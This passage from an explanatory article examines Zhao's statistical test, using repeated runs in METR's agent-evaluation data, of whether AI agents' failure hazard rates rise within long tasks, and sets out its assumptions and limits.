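The first two rows are close, so it would take a lot of data to tell a slightly falling hazard rate from a constant one. The most extreme result is 50%, which occurs when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest.

Economists use a related method to find out whether a state such as unemployment becomes harder to leave over time or whether the people who could leave easily have left first. They observe several spells for the same person. Their data are richer than METR's because they include the time when each spell ended.

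The direction of the test doesn't depend on the power-law shape. Whatever the pattern of hazard within tasks, the sideways distance between the two curves shows how much longer a task must be for the total hazard to double. If the average hazard rate up to any point never rises, doubling the total takes at least twice the length, so the distance is at least one. A distance reliably below one is therefore evidence that the average hazard rate rises somewhere, though not necessarily everywhere. Similarly, a distance above one wouldn't prove that hazard rates fall throughout.

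### METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied the test to METR's two public releases of results. The older has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. They share 155 tasks, so the newer isn't an independent replication of the older.

Zhao first fits METR's curve to each model's success rates, then calculates the share of pairs of runs on each task in which both runs succeeded. If an agent passes six of eight runs, 30 of the 56 ordered pairs, or 54%, contain two successes. Squaring the success rate of 75% would give 56%, which is slightly too high because it allows a run to be paired with itself. Zhao then fits a second curve with the same slope to these shares, and its horizontal distance from the first is the estimate of 1/k. Zhao repeats the calculation 1,000 times with resampled families of similar tasks to get 95% intervals.

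No model in either release had an interval for 1/k that lay entirely above one. Zhao tried many variations, such as leaving out very short tasks or weighting tasks differently, and the result held for all 626 combinations of model and variation that used every pair of runs and counted as formal evidence. The test therefore gives no sign that hazard rates fall within tasks, but it doesn't rule this out, because many of the intervals extend both below and above one.

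The results for the leading models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, suggest a rising hazard rate. The table shows how many of the leading models with enough data had an interval entirely below one.

| Runs and tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from separate batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
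| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks timed on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | too few data | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5 in the older release, pairs of runs from separate batches give a 1/k of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Two runs of a task both succeeded about as often as a single run succeeded on tasks 1.23 times as long. Under a constant hazard rate, those tasks would be twice as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, which is only in the newer release, separate batches give an estimate of 0.57, but the interval extends to 1.05 and so includes the constant-hazard value of 1.

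Zhao compares these figures with an analysis of the same data by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, who measured how much shorter the 50% horizon becomes if an agent must succeed in four out of four runs. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter. On average it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a 1/k a little above 0.6.

In the newer release, however, the finding depends on how METR obtained its human times. When the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed on people, none of the ten leading models has an interval entirely below one. The same is true of the six that can be analysed on tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. Across all models in the newer release, the median 1/k is 0.66 on the full suite, 0.78 on tasks timed on people and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times.

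Zhao suggests two possible causes, errors in the times and a changing mix of tasks, without deciding between them. Random errors in the times can inflate 1/k, which would explain why the tasks with estimated times give the highest figure, but not why the full suite gives a lower figure than either of its parts. The lower figure for the full suite suggests that combining two different kinds of task adds to the apparent agreement between runs, although the figure for tasks with estimated times includes only the 13 of 20 models that had enough of those tasks.

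The number of models with values below one is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Zhao did not correct for multiple comparisons and the models attempted largely the same tasks, as they did in Hamilton's fits.

### What the test assumes

The test treats two runs of the same task as independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. METR often launched runs in batches, and a server problem could make every run in a batch fail. A model that answers nearly the same way each time could also produce identical runs. Either would make runs agree more often, which would make the hazard rate appear to rise. In one of Zhao's examples, a correlation of only 0.1 between runs lowers the estimate of 1/k from its true value of 0.5 to 0.37.

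That is why the rows for separate batches matter. Zhao put runs in different batches if a gap of at least an hour separated their start times. Separating batches removes the effect of a temporary fault, but not of anything that persists from one batch to the next. In principle, comparing pairs of runs within batches with pairs across batches could measure the extra correlation. For the leading models in the older release, the estimate was 0.17, with an interval from -0.43 to 0.82. A correlation between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the model, would raise the estimate of 1/k to one, and the interval is too wide to rule out those values.

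The choice of which tasks to repeat could also distort the result. If METR reran hard, long tasks more often than others, the tasks with several runs would not be a fair sample. Zhao gives two artificial examples in which such selection raises the estimate of 1/k from its true value of 1 to 1.14 and 1.73. Errors in this direction would hide a rising hazard rate, but selection could also lower the estimate.

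Errors in human times probably make the test conservative. If recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the success curve looks too shallow and the sideways distance between the curves too large. When Zhao tried to correct for this using METR's method of adding noise, the median 1/k for the leading models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older. But if the true times scatter around the recorded ones, as might happen when an expert assigns similar estimates to a group of tasks, the errors don't change the distance and this correction is too large.

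The estimates also assume that the success curve is log-logistic, which there is reason to doubt for METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, a pattern that a log-logistic curve can't reproduce. Zhao derives an expression for the error that a wrong curve introduces but has no general limit on its size. When Zhao replaced the log-logistic curve with one that only had to keep falling, every interval included 1. Those intervals were too wide to reveal much about the hazard rate, but they show that much of the test's apparent precision comes from the choice of curve.

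One check supports Zhao's frailty model fairly well. If the model's assumptions hold, three runs of a task should all succeed as often as one run of a task 3^(1/k) times as long, with the same k as for pairs of runs. The estimates of k from pairs and from triples differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older. Among the leading AI models, they differed significantly for one of ten in the newer release and none of five in the older.

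### Rising hazard rates or harder long tasks

The distribution of frailty must also be the same at every task length. This is doubtful, because METR's longer tasks tend to be messier. If frailty tends to grow with task length as t^b, the total hazard of a task grows as t^(k+b), and the test measures k + b instead of k. For example, if the hazard rate is constant within every task (k = 1) and b is 0.5, the test would give a shape of 1.5. The repeated runs would still fit Zhao's model perfectly, so no check on the fit could reveal the mistake.

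Zhao therefore offers two readings of a k above 1. Under the prefix assumption, the agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on, perhaps because its errors compound. Without that assumption, task difficulty may grow faster than the time humans take. A k below 1 would also be ambiguous, because longer tasks may have fewer steps per hour.

A low 1/k can also mean that an agent's failures involve little chance. The agent from the Project Euler discussion, which fails only at randomly placed obstacles, gets the same outcome on every run of a task. The curve for two successes therefore coincides with the success curve, so 1/k is zero and k is infinite. This is literally correct, because the hazard rate on any given task is zero until the agent reaches an obstacle, where it is certain to fail. But the agent does not get worse as it works. Obstacles are as likely in the first hour as in the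 ninth, and an agent that started afresh at any point would do exactly as well.

METR's results may partly reflect differences between tasks. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent's success on these tasks seems to depend largely on what the task requires. The time a skilled person needs is a rough guide to that, and a 50% success rate at a given length may often mean that the agent reliably completes about half the tasks of that length and reliably fails the rest.

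Repeated runs remove the effect of differences between tasks, but runs of the same task can also differ in ways that affect the whole run, such as starting with a poor plan. The weaker runs of each task then fail first, which lowers k. So even if all the other objections were answered, a k below 1 wouldn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.
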